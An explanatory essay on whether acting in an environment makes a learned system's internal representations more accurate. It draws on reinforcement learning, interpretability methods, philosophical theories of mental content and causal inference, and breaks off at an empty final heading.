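# Does acting in an environment make a learned system's internal representations more accurate?

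## What is the argument that acting keeps representations accurate?

A learned system is a computer system, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Examples include chatbots, game-playing programs and many robot controllers. A learned system's representations are internal states that carry information about something and that the system uses to produce its behaviour. A representation is accurate to the extent that it matches the environment. It is useful to the extent that it helps the system reach its goals or earn reward, which it can do without being accurate.

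Some learned systems only process data that people have collected for them. Others act, and their actions affect what they observe next. According to an old idea in philosophy, psychology and robotics, a system that acts on a false representation will tend to fail, and it can learn from the failure. In a recent version of this argument, *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) argue that the world exceeds any finite description, so an agent has to stay in contact with it and use feedback to adjust its actions and recalibrate its expectations. They also cite Silver and Sutton (2025), who argue that an agent's data can keep improving only if the agent gathers the data itself. The enactive theories that Rafiee and Sutton draw on describe the same feedback between action and perception, but do not depend on the further conclusion that it makes representations more accurate.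 These theories judge perception by how skilfully an agent deals with its environment, and they reject the idea of an inner copy that is more or less faithful.

### The loop, and two ways of training

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, describes the loop between agent and environment in standard notation. At time $t$ the environment is in some state $s_t$. The agent receives an observation $o_t$, which may reveal only part of that state, and takes an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state with probability $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, and the agent gets a new observation. The agent's history, $h_t = (o_0, a_0, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, is everything it has observed and done before choosing $a_t$. A policy $\pi(a_t \mid h_t, g)$ is the rule the agent uses to choose an action, given its history and its task $g$. A world model is information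 in the agent that predicts what the environment will do next, given an action. Zhu stresses that such a model only needs to capture the aspects of the environment that matter for its purpose.

In reinforcement learning, the agent also receives a reward, a number that measures progress on the task. The training procedure adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that actions that led to more total reward become more likely. Nobody supplies a true description of the environment. In "model-free" reinforcement learning, no part of the agent is trained to predict the environment either, so any world model has to arise as a by-product of earning reward.

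Language models, by contrast, start out as passive learners, which neither choose nor cause their data. Given a prompt, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In an example from *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), the prompt is "New Orleans is in", and a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability. Pre-training compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next in a passage, adjusts the weights to make that token more probable, and repeats this over a large part of the internet. The passage stays the same whatever the model predicts. Developers then usually fine-tune the model, often by reinforcement learning on people's ratings of its answers. At that stage its outputs affect its score, but the score records a rater's opinion.

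Next-token prediction may still produce accurate representations. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that denying this confuses goals with means, because a system can track the truth as a means to some other end. Humans do so in some domains, although evolution selected them for reproduction. Conversely, rewarding a system for success does not by itself make it track the truth.

### The argument in steps

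Suppose that a delivery robot carries medicines from a hospital pharmacy to the wards. The short route to Ward 6 runs through a corridor, and last week someone locked the corridor door. The robot believes that the corridor is open. "Belief" here means only what a system takes to be so about its environment, as read from its internal states, its statements or its choices. The argument then runs:

1. The robot perceives. It reads its own position and its destination.
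2. It infers a belief. From these readings and its memory of earlier trips, it concludes that the corridor is open.
3. It acts on the belief. It drives up to the door and pushes.
4. It perceives the result. Its wheels turn, but its position does not change.
5. The robot changes. Either it revises the belief and takes the long way round, or, if such failures keep happening during training, the training procedure alters its weights until it stops driving at the door.
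6. So beliefs that keep producing failed actions cannot last, and the beliefs that do last tend to be accurate.

The observation in step 4 exposes the error, because it is improbable if the corridor is open and to be expected if it is locked. Say that the robot begins 95% sure that the corridor is open, that its wheels slip on 2% of pushes at an open door, and that a locked door always stops it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the corridor is open after one push without movement is

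$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.02}{0.95 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 1} \approx 0.28,$$

and a second failed push takes it below 1%.

Now suppose that every parcel goes to Ward 2, in the other direction. What the robot observes on those trips is equally probable whether the corridor is locked or open, so the same rule leaves the robot 95% sure that the corridor is open, however many parcels it delivers successfully. A robot with the opposite error, believing that an open corridor is locked, may never try the door. Such a belief is self-confirming because it leads to actions whose results never contradict it.

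Even when the robot does push, it may correct the wrong belief. Standing still is evidence that something is wrong, but a trolley behind the door or a worn wheel would produce the same reading. A robot that is very sure of the corridor and less sure of its wheels will give up its belief that the wheels work, even if its mistake is about the corridor.

Step 4 closely resembles a real experiment. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to train agents to reach a given point in virtual copies of real houses. The agents had no vision or touch and sensed only their own changes in position and heading, yet they reached the goal in about 95% of trials in houses that were new to them. Such an agent can detect a wall only as the robot detects the door, by trying to move forward and getting less far than usual.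 The researchers trained a simple classifier to read from the agent's memory whether its last action had ended in a collision. The classifier was right 98% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### What the argument takes for granted

The argument fails in the Ward 2 case because the robot's false belief never affects what it does. The argument requires that such a belief affect action, which is one of four premises the numbered steps leave unstated.

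The argument also assumes that the robot observes the result. Suppose that the position signal drops out near the door, and the robot estimates its position by counting turns of its wheels. If it pushes forward and its wheels spin in place, it will calculate that it has reached the far side, so it will keep the belief it acted on even though the action failed.

The learner must also be able to change. Agents built on language models act by calling software tools. When a call fails, almost every agent framework adds the failed call to the model's transcript word for word, followed by the error message. This assumes that a model which reads the error will avoid repeating it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of agents built on small language models, accepts that assumption for capable models but reports small ones repeating calls that have just failed.

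Finally, success has to depend on the fact being represented. If a porter with a key stands by the door all day and opens it whenever the robot arrives, every delivery succeeds and the robot keeps representing the locked corridor as open.

Even where all four premises hold, the conclusion covers only the facts that the robot's tasks test. The rest of the robot's picture of the hospital can be completely wrong.

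### Two timescales of correction

Step 5 can happen through either of two quite different processes. Belief revision is quick and happens during a task, changing the contents of the system's memory while the weights stay fixed. Training is slower and changes the weights over many tasks.

The blind agents show both. Their memory starts empty in every trial and holds only what the agent has gathered since. Without memory they almost never reached the goal, and their performance kept improving until the memory covered about a thousand steps. Wijmans and colleagues then copied an agent's final memory into a second agent and sent it from the same start to the same goal. The second agent scored 85% on a measure that compares each path with the shortest possible one, while the first scored 63%. Memories from an untrained network helped no more than an empty memory did. So training had taught the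 agents to build a map within minutes of arriving in a house they had never been in, rather than storing a map of it in advance.

Training can also store facts directly in the weights. When the researchers trained an agent in a single house with fixed coordinates, it memorised the shortest paths there. It succeeded every time in that house and never in a new one. It therefore matters whether the robot's false belief about a corridor is in its memory or its weights. One failed push may be enough to correct the memory, but if the hospital wipes that memory every night and the weights still favour the corridor, the robot will try the door again the next morning.

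Both processes can leave a belief wrong. Revision during a task needs fresh evidence. *Ask the World Before Acting* (2026) points out that the stored beliefs of language-model agents go out of date as the environment changes during a long task, and that an agent cannot reliably correct them by reflecting on the information it already has. Training affects beliefs only through behaviour, so it can fix the behaviour without fixing the belief. Reward falls when the robot drives at the door, so training makes that action rarer. A change in the weights that marks the corridor as locked would do this, but so would one that leaves the corridor marked as open and adds a habit of turning left at the pharmacy. The robot would make the same deliveries either way, and the difference would show if somebody asked it for a list of open corridors.

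### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that acting keeps a system "in touch with the world" may mean any of three things.

Proponents of the argument may mean that acting gives representations their content, that is, makes them about something. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) reviews the philosophical problem behind this. If a horse in poor light triggers the same internal state as a dog, correlation alone cannot determine whether the state represents dogs or dogs and dimly lit horses. The philosopher Nicholas Shea proposes that states acquire content as a system learns from feedback and settles into stable patterns of success and failure. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo, 2023), however, argues that embodiment is neither necessary nor sufficient for an artificial system's states to refer to the world. Whoever is right, having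 content is different from being accurate, since the robot's belief must be about the corridor before it can be wrong about it.

The numbered steps conclude with a different claim, that acting makes representations accurate. This implies that a similar system that had only watched would be wrong more often. The robot could have learned about the lock without acting, from a message sent by the porter. Evidence for the claim therefore has to compare learners that act with learners that do not. The map-building result does not provide this comparison, since Wijmans and colleagues used untrained networks and empty memories as their controls.

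The remaining claim is that competent action requires accurate representations, however the agent acquired them. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this. Any agent that does well enough at a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, whatever its architecture or training. This includes agents trained by watching, so the theorem doesn't show that learning by acting has an advantage. It also doesn't cover agents that are competent only at a narrow task, such as the robot that serves only Ward 2. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) observe that a program could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a lookup table of move sequences, and they see little point in saying that it has a model of the game.

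### How researchers measure accuracy

None of these claims is testable without some way of finding out what a system represents. Researchers have three, and each can mislead.

The most common way to check a representation is with a probe, a simple model trained to read a fact about the environment from a network's internal states. Li and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, where the world is a living room and the candidate model is the robot's position on a floor plan. The network contains that model if some simple function, typically a linear one, maps its internal states to the correct position on the plan. They also check the input, because if an equally simple function could read the position directly from it, the network has learned nothing significant.

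Probes can find information that a network never uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, treats high probe accuracy as evidence that information is present, not that the network depends on it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compared the two in an image network trained to count objects. In the middle layers, the count was hard to read from the parts of the network that correspond to the objects, yet swapping the states of those parts between images changed the answer. In the last layers, probes could read the count from the same parts with over 90% accuracy, but swapping their states no longer changed the answer.

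A probe can also detect something that merely accompanies the fact. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes that seemed to detect whether a language model took a sentence to be true. On a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60% once the test included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". False beliefs are especially hard to identify because researchers fit a probe to the facts. When the probe gives the wrong answer about the locked corridor, the robot may hold a false belief, no belief, or a true belief in a form that the probe cannot detect.

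The second method is to change an internal state and watch the behaviour. If changing the robot's state from "open" to "locked" makes it take the long way round, it was using that state. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applied this method to a game-playing agent, using probes to locate its internal plans and then rewriting them. Edits to the agent's own route worked 90 to 99% of the time, depending on the layer, against roughly 30% for edits based on randomly initialised probes. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) changed the scene instead of the internal state. They altered only one feature of a scene in the game Crafter and watched how the agent's estimate of future reward changed. They concluded that this estimate comes to contain a world model after long training.

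Editing a network can put it into a state that it would never reach on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found this to be common across a wide range of editing methods. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how misleading this can be by planting hidden pathways in language models that stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt. They then used a popular method to search for the edit most likely to flip an answer. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", for three of the four kinds of pathway, 81 to 100% of the search's successes ran mainly through the planted pathway, which the model never normally used. How often this happens in unmodified models is less clear. Liu and Chen saw almost no sign of it in two older model families, but in a newer one, about 30% of the successes of one restricted search on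 a grammar task looked suspect. An edit that avoids this problem shows that the robot uses its belief about the corridor, but checking whether the belief is true requires comparing it with the actual door.

The last method needs no access to the inside of the system. Richens and colleagues reconstruct a world model from an agent's choices between goals. In a simplified version, the robot must reach the far side of the building either through the corridor or by a lift that works 60% of the time. If it chooses the corridor, its policy treats the corridor as more likely to succeed. Repeating the choice with different lift reliabilities narrows down the success rate that the policy implies for the corridor. Their proof assumes that the agent succeeds nearly as often as the best possible one. Under that assumption, the estimates approximate how the environment really behaves, rather than record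 what the agent believes. To recover the agent's own model, including its false beliefs, one has to assume instead that it chooses well given what it believes.

This method can underestimate a system. An agent that knows the building but plans badly will make choices that hide its knowledge, though a probe might still find it. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent pursues only immediate, one-step goals, its choices reveal nothing about how the environment works. Their main proof also requires that the agent observe the whole state of its environment. This condition can hold if a door is always locked, because that is a fixed fact about where the robot can go, but it fails if someone locks the door on some days, out of the robot's sight.

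## Does success in action fix what a representation means, or whether it is right?

To check whether a representation is accurate, a researcher compares it with the fact it is about, which requires deciding what the representation's content is. The content of a belief determines its truth condition, which is how the world has to be for the belief to be true. Two families of theory derive content from success in action. If either is right, the link between success and truth comes partly from the definition of content, so the claim that acting weeds out false beliefs is partly true by definition.

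### Success semantics

The older theory goes back to Frank Ramsey, who in 1927 described a chicken that refuses to eat a certain kind of caterpillar. Refusing is useful if and only if the caterpillars are poisonous, and Ramsey proposed that this is enough for the chicken to believe that they are poisonous. J. T. Whyte extended the idea in 1990 from simple cases like this one to every belief, and *Success semantics* (Nanay, 2012) examines that extension. On Whyte's version, a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the actions it causes will fulfil the desires behind them.

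Suppose an internal state S sends the hospital robot down the corridor whenever it has a parcel for Ward 6. Those trips succeed if the corridor is passable, so S means that the corridor is passable.

Simon Blackburn objected that no single belief guarantees success, because an agent that is right about one thing can fail through being wrong about another. The robot may be right about the corridor and wrong about where Ward 6 is. The usual reply is to compare several actions that share a belief. Let $t_1$ be the truth condition of S, $t_2$ that of the robot's belief about where Ward 6 is, and $t_3$ that of its belief about where the laundry is. Then

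$$\text{the Ward 6 trip succeeds if } t_1 \wedge t_2, \qquad \text{the laundry trip succeeds if } t_1 \wedge t_3,$$

and $t_1$ is what the two conditions have in common. With enough trips, these "simultaneous equations" are supposed to settle the content of all the beliefs together.

Successful actions fix what beliefs mean only if true beliefs are enough for success, which Blackburn and Robert Brandom both deny. In Nanay's example, someone goes to a kitchen cupboard for cookies, rightly believing that they are inside but not knowing that the door is locked. The action fails even though every belief behind it is true. Whyte answers that the person also falsely believed that nothing stood in the way.

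Nanay argues that the answer fails however Whyte defines this extra belief. If Whyte means a belief that people need in order to be motivated to act, the problem is that a person can reach for a cupboard without any view about locks, and people often try things that they think may not work. If he means whatever further belief must be true for success to be guaranteed, then true beliefs guarantee success only by definition, and the theory is empty.

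Nanay defends a narrower theory, which covers only the states that directly guide a movement. Ramsey had been just as cautious, and explicitly excluded beliefs that people express in words. This would exclude most of what a chatbot's states seem to be about.

### Content from a history of selection

According to teleosemantics, what a state represents depends on how it came to exist. The theories surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) start from the biological notion of function. A heart's function is to pump blood because past hearts helped their owners survive and reproduce by pumping it. A diseased heart has the same function even if it cannot pump. Similarly, if selection or learning preserved an internal state because it tracked danger, the state represents danger, and it is wrong when there is no danger. These theories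 can therefore account for error, which is hard for a theory based on correlation alone.

Ruth Millikan's version focuses on whatever uses the representation. A beaver that senses danger slaps its tail on the water, and other beavers dive for cover. Beavers still respond this way because diving has helped them when there really was danger, so the splash means "danger here, now". It keeps this meaning even if many splashes are false alarms, provided that enough were right for the response to benefit beavers overall.

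David Papineau first defines a desire as being for whatever effect led selection to favour it. On his account, a belief is then true if the actions based on it will satisfy the desires it works with. If a desire for food and some belief together send a person to the fridge, the belief is that there is food in the fridge. This is success semantics with an evolutionary account of desire added, so it has the same problem with obstacles.

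Nicholas Shea's theory is the easiest to apply to machines, because it accepts learning or deliberate design in place of evolution. For Shea, a system has representations only if it can produce its result from a range of inputs and in a range of conditions, using internal components that correspond to features of the environment. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes does not meet this standard, while one that also closes them when the light changes barely meets it.

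### The frog's score

These theories disagree about what a frog represents when it flicks its tongue. The frog does this at anything small, dark and moving, and usually catches a fly. Millikan holds that the state behind the tongue-flick means "frog food", because food made the reflex worth having. Karen Neander holds that it means "small, dark, moving thing", because evolution cannot have selected a frog's eyes for responding to nutritional value, which they cannot detect. Manolo Martínez's theory implies that it means something close to "fly".

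Suppose a frog snaps 100 times, at 80 flies, 12 other edible insects and 8 pellets thrown by a researcher. If its internal state means "fly", the state was right 80 times. If it means "frog food", it was right 92 times, and if it means "small, dark, moving thing", it was right every time. On the last reading, which is Neander's, a healthy frog makes no mistake when it snaps at a pellet. That reading still allows for error, because frogs with certain brain injuries try to catch an experimenter's hand or their own limbs.

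Without the pellets and the other insects, all three scores are 100%. As Jerry Fodor pointed out, a history of successful snapping at flies is also a history of successful snapping at small, dark, moving things. So if the frog moved to a pond full of pellets, two researchers could disagree about whether its accuracy had collapsed or it was only eating worse.

Paul Pietroski invented a case that makes the disagreement harder to dismiss. The kimu are colour-blind animals until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things trigger and that they enjoy. Every morning these kimu climb a hill to see something red. The mutation spreads only because the climb happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state means "no snorf here", and the kimu do not represent red at all. But if someone planted a red flag among the snorf,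 the kimu would walk straight up to it. Pietroski would say that they saw red and were right about it, while Millikan's theory implies that they were wrong about the snorf.

A training environment can easily produce the same ambiguity. If every open door in the robot's training had a green lamp above it, the internal state that sends the robot through may represent an open door or a green lamp. A researcher who trains a probe on doors labelled "open" and "locked" has assumed the first reading before measuring anything.

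### How much of the link is built in?

In the last section, a porter with a key let the robot through a locked door every time, so the robot always succeeded despite an apparently false belief. Success semantics removes this counterexample by defining what a state means as the condition that guarantees the success of the actions it causes. The robot's corridor trips are guaranteed to succeed if the door will open when it arrives, so its state means that the door will open, which is true. Nothing about the robot, the porter or the door has changed. Someone who defines content this way cannot report as a discovery that successful robots have true beliefs, because the definition already implies it.

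Teleosemantics assumes a weaker link between success and truth. It requires a state to have been true on the occasions that explain why it persisted, but these can be a minority of its occurrences, as the beaver example shows. Past truth also doesn't guarantee truth in new circumstances, as the example of the kimu with the flag shows. The theory leaves open whether a learner that acts ends up with truer beliefs than one that watches, since some kind of selection operates on both.

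To test the argument without circularity, researchers have to choose the fact first, without relying on the success they want to explain. They might ask whether the door is locked when nobody is holding it open, and then check the robot's state against the door. Researchers tested the blind agents' memory of collisions this way. The test measures how accurate the state is about the chosen fact. A successful agent can score low, which a test of the argument needs to allow, but the measure doesn't prove that the state has that fact as its content.

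### Beliefs tested in bundles

Even when a belief's meaning is fixed, an action tests the belief only in combination with other beliefs and a desire. Alvin Plantinga used this to argue that evolution gives no assurance that human beliefs are mostly true. Law (2009) describes the example in *Plantinga’s Belief-Cum-Desire Argument Refuted*. Paul, a prehistoric hominid, meets a hungry tiger and runs away. He might do so because he thinks it is dangerous. But he might also take it for a big friendly cat, want to pet it, and believe that running away is the best way to pet it. Or he might think he is in a 1,600-metre race and the tiger is the starting signal. Evolution selects behaviour, and Paul runs away in all three cases.

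One reply is that Paul's luck depends on that one desire, and that the same false belief would harm him if he wanted something else. Listing the combinations shows that this reply is only partly right.

| What Paul believes running from a tiger achieves | What he wants | What he does | Does he survive? | Does he get what he wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petting it (false) | To pet it | Runs | Yes | No |
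| Petting it (false) | To keep away from it | Stays | No | No |
| Getting away from it (true) | To pet it | Walks up to it | No | Briefly |
| Getting away from it (true) | To keep away from it | Runs | Yes | Yes |

If survival is the only feedback, varying Paul's desires does not favour the true belief, because each belief saves him once and kills him once. The true belief does better only in the last column, where the feedback is whether he got what he wanted. Plantinga's Paul runs from tigers all his life and never pets one, so he would have to be unable to learn from disappointment to keep his false belief.

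A training procedure that rewards one fixed outcome resembles the survival column, because a false belief can last if some other error in the system cancels it. If the procedure instead gives the agent a different goal each time and rewards it for reaching that goal, it resembles the last column. The agent then can't make up for a false belief by wanting something odd, unless it also misreads the goal in a way that happens to cancel the false belief.

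Law's own reply keeps the desires fixed and varies the situations. He grants Plantinga that a single false belief can combine with a desire to produce useful behaviour, but denies that this works for a faulty way of forming beliefs. His example is a hominid who expects the opposite of whatever has happened before. The hominid has seen that those who eat go on living, so he concludes that eating kills. If he also wants to die, he eats and survives. But he has also seen that those who hunt get food, so he concludes that hunting brings none. Since he wants to eat, he stays at home and starves. With a reliable method, an ordinary desire to stay alive would be enough. No set of inborn desires can make every conclusion of the hominid's method lead to useful behaviour, and evolution cannot fit his desires in advance to the particular conclusions he will draw.

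Law is less certain about perception. An animal that mistook every tiger for a rabbit could survive if it wanted to run away from rabbits. Law argues that such pairings of false beliefs and desires fail in complicated tasks, like crossing a narrow ledge with teammates while one of them distracts a snake. He just about manages to invent a false belief that would get one hungry hominid along the ledge, namely that a little man at the far end hands out sticks for tickling, which the hominid enjoys. But if the next meal lies across a chasm that the team has to bridge with a tree trunk, the same belief will make them walk off the edge. Law also considers a subtler fault, seeing the shapes of things correctly but their locations wrongly. His evidence that this would fail too is that he tried to imagine a version that would work for the team and couldn't, and he leaves it to his opponents to produce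 one. Simulations with many tasks are a better way to test this than imagining cases.

Suppose that the animal's "rabbit" state makes it behave, in every situation and whatever it wants, exactly as is appropriate around tigers. No amount of experience could expose or correct this mismatch. But on Papineau's theory there is nothing to correct, because a state that leads to success only when a tiger is present means "tiger", and the observer was wrong to call it "rabbit". In this case, the reply to Plantinga depends on the theory of content.

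Law later used that dependence to argue against Plantinga. Fodor had replied to Plantinga that human minds may have evolved as they did because they produced true beliefs that were useful. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Naturalism Defeated*, Plantinga's reply to another critic was mainly that truth can help an animal only if the content of its beliefs affects what it does, which he thought doubtful if nothing supernatural exists. Law (2012) answers in *Naturalism, Evolution and True Belief* that this does not matter if a conceptual link ties content to behaviour, because selection for the right behaviour then favours true beliefs even if content itself causes nothing. That may defeat Plantinga's argument, but it relies on the same built-in link between content and behaviour that made the porter's door count as open.

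### Can a system trained on text represent anything but text?

Language models seem to lack the kind of success these theories need. They learn by predicting text, so one objection is that they can represent only text. In 1990 Stevan Harnad compared symbol-processing programs to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more unknown symbols. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller updated the argument by imagining an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two castaways on separate islands. The octopus learns the statistics of their messages so well that it can cut the cable and answer both castaways itself, but it has never encountered the coconuts that the messages are about.

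Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière reply in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They ask how the vectors (lists of numbers) inside a network can be about things in the world without a person to interpret them. They take two conditions from teleosemantics. For a state to be about a thing, it must carry information about that thing, and training must have selected the state because it carries that information.

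They think the first condition is easy to meet, even though the information reaches the model through the people who wrote the text. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think about it because others have told them about it.

Selection is harder, since pre-training rewards a model only for predicting the next token. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument therefore concerns fine-tuning. They imagine judges who rank a model's answers only by factual accuracy, and a training method that makes the preferred answers more likely. This training keeps internal states because they help the model get facts right, so those states have the function of tracking those facts. They keep that function even if the model sometimes makes things up.

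Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, more tentatively, that prediction alone can be enough in narrow domains. Their example is Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict moves from transcripts of the board game Othello. Researchers found that the network encoded the state of the board. When they edited the encoding so that an opponent's piece became the network's own, its predicted moves changed to suit the new board. There are far more possible move sequences than board positions, so tracking the board takes less capacity than memorising sequences. But Othello has fixed rules and a fixed set of pieces, and Coelho Mollo and Millière do not assume that the result carries over to ordinary text.

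Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that fine-tuning should decide whether a model's states are about the world, since it is a finishing step that contributes little to the model's abilities. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that ability and content are separate matters, and that many simple animals have states with content. They also accept that if a network came by chance to have exactly the same weights as a trained chatbot, its states would be about nothing, because no training had selected them. Every probe would give the same reading on both networks, so on this theory a probe alone cannot establish what a state represents.

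*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies the same selection criterion but reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics (which words tend to appear together), and that fine-tuning then redirects their representations towards the beliefs people express in text and in the labels they give to outputs. It adds that a system may be able to understand things without representing the world. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, similarly objects that language models get their connection to the world from human raters. Teleosemantics became credible by explaining animals that selection shaped to feed and flee, and Cojocariu thinks it is no longer convincing for systems shaped to produce adequate language.

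This dispute has the same structure as the frog problem. The frog could be representing a fly or just a small, dark, moving thing, and the model could be representing what is true or what the judges think is true. The model's two options coincide whenever the judges are right. But suppose the judges wrongly think the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and the model learns to agree. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, the model misrepresents the wall, while on the other account it correctly represents what people believe.

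Neander has a rule for deciding whether a state is about a nearby cause or a distant one. A frog's visual system responds to light as a means of responding to the object that reflected it, so its states are about the object. Similarly, a model's states would be about the facts if training selected them for tracking judges' opinions as a means of tracking facts. The developers may have intended this, but the training procedure rewards agreement with the judges even where they are wrong. That favours the ICML paper's reading unless, as Shea allows, a designer's intentions can determine what a state is about.

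### What changes when the model acts with tools

Some language models can write commands that a computer runs, and they receive the output as text. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, this can change what a model's states represent only if the results affect its weights. In SayCan, a robot system, a language model breaks an instruction into steps and a separate controller carries them out. Nobody retrained the language model on whether the steps worked, so its states represent exactly what they did before it was connected to the robot. RT-2's developers trained the model itself to choose actions that achieve physical goals, which plausibly gave some of its states new content. By the same reasoning, connecting a finished chatbot to a search engine adds nothing to what its weights represent, but reinforcement learning on whether its commands work can.

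The model may not have to act for itself. In a 2026 post on their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that recent robot models train on recorded sequences of actions, among other data. Their account therefore seems to allow a model to acquire content about handling objects from actions that someone else performed successfully.

Whether tools answer the text-only objection depends on what the objection is. If the problem is that a model receives only symbols, tools do not help, because a command's output is more symbols. Tools do solve the problem if it is that nothing the model does affects the things its words describe, since a command can delete the file it names. The ICML paper's objection about what did the selecting and Cojocariu's objection about raters should both weaken when the reward depends on whether a program ran instead of on a person's opinion. On Nanay's narrow theory, the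 states that directly guide a tool call are the best candidates for content, but they do not give content to a model's remarks about uranium. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, already find strong evidence that language models represent the world, because their internal states carry information about it. On that view, tools could make a model's representations more accurate, but the model would not need tools to represent the world.

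Training with tools does not remove the frog's ambiguity either. Suppose training preserves a state because the commands that follow it usually run without an error. The state could mean that a file exists or that the next command will work. These two interpretations differ when a file exists but the model doesn't have permission to open it. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of such systems may be partly "alien", tracking features that matter for reward but match no human concept. A probe for "the file exists" would then count some states as errors even though they accurately represented something else.

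## What can an agent learn by acting that it could not learn by watching?

A learner that only watches can predict its data perfectly and still be wrong about what would happen if somebody changed something. Suppose that a weather station's log has two columns, one for whether the barometer needle was low (X) and one for whether a storm followed (Y). The log leaves out the air pressure (U). Pressure is low half the time, the needle copies it exactly, and a storm follows with probability 0.9 when the pressure is low and 0.1 when it is not. In the log, therefore,

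$$P(Y \mid X = \text{low}) = 0.9,$$

and anyone who forecasts storms from the needle will do well. Then a technician starts pushing the needle down on randomly chosen days. This is an intervention, which means setting a variable by acting on it instead of observing the value it happens to take. The usual notation for it is "do". Pushing the needle has no effect on the air, so the pressure is still low only half the time:

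$$P(Y \mid do(X = \text{low})) = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5.$$

A learner could calculate the second number from the log only if it already knew that needles don't cause storms, because at least three causal explanations fit the log equally well.

| Causal story | Chance of a storm when the needle happens to be low | Chance of a storm when someone forces it low |
|---|---|---|
| Air pressure moves the needle and causes storms | 0.9 | 0.5 |
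| The needle causes storms | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| An approaching storm moves the needle | 0.9 | 0.5 |

More days of data won't help, because any given log is equally likely under all three stories. Adding a column for pressure wouldn't separate the first two either, because needle and pressure always agree, so the log can't show which of them the storms depend on. A few dozen pushes would rule out the second story, but not decide between the first and the third. *Test-Time Learning of Causal Structure from Interventional Data* (2026) describes the general pattern. Observation can narrow the possible causal graphs (diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its effect) to a set that more observation can't narrow further, but interventions can.

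A learner that believes barometer needles cause storms will keep that belief as long as it only makes forecasts, because the belief never leads to a failed action. In a similar example that Rafiee and Sutton borrow, a system that has watched many traffic lights can predict green, yellow and red in order without having learned how to change the sequence, for instance by pressing the button at a crossing.

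### When the learner also has to find the variables

The weather log's columns were already labelled, but a robot with a camera receives only pixels and has to work out which variables determine them. Causal representation learning is the study of when a learner can recover both these hidden variables and the causal links between them.

Watching alone is not enough here either. Suppose that images of a room differ only in the position of a ball, $z_1$, and the brightness of a lamp, $z_2$, which vary independently, each with a standard normal distribution. A network could encode each image as $z_1$ and $z_2$, or as

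$$\frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The second pair is also independent and standard normal, and it contains the same information. With a suitable decoder, it generates the same images with the same probabilities, so the images provide no evidence for one pair over the other. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) proves more generally that whenever there are two or more independent hidden variables, infinitely many models fit the observations equally well, unless the learner makes further assumptions.

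The mixed code describes every image correctly, and a probe could read both the ball and the lamp from it. It leads to errors when part of a system treats one of its numbers as a separate thing in the room. Changing only the first number would make the system represent the ball as rolling whenever the lamp dims. Interventions can distinguish the two codes, because actually dimming the lamp changes both numbers in the mixed code but only one in the code that represents the ball and lamp separately.

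Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, turned this idea into a theorem. It assumes the following:

1. The observations are $X = f(Z)$, where $Z$ is a list of $d$ hidden variables. The function $f$ is unknown and can be very complicated, but it is smooth and never maps two hidden states to the same observation.
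2. Each hidden variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus Gaussian noise, and no variable is its own cause, even indirectly.
3. The learner has one dataset without interventions and several others, each from an intervention on a single hidden variable. It doesn't know which variable.
4. Every hidden variable is the target of at least one intervention.
5. Each intervention is "perfect", meaning that it cuts the target off from its usual causes and lets it vary randomly on its own.

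Any two models of this kind that generate the same datasets must then have the same hidden variables and causal graph, except that the variables may differ in order and scale. These differences are harmless. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) gives the example of two models that store a red block and a blue block in opposite slots but make identical predictions and decisions.

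The proof uses the ratio between an image's probability with an intervention and its probability without one. However complicated $f$ is, the logarithm of this ratio depends only on the target variable and on one weighted sum of the target and its causes. Each comparison therefore gives some information about a single variable.

Buchholz and colleagues note that the theorem requires at least $d$ interventions, and that interventions which only weaken the link between a variable and its causes reveal at most which variables come before which. They also show that fixing a variable at one exact value isn't enough when $f$ is this general. A technician could therefore satisfy the theorem's conditions by pushing the needle to random positions, but not by always pushing it to the same mark.

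### What later work has added

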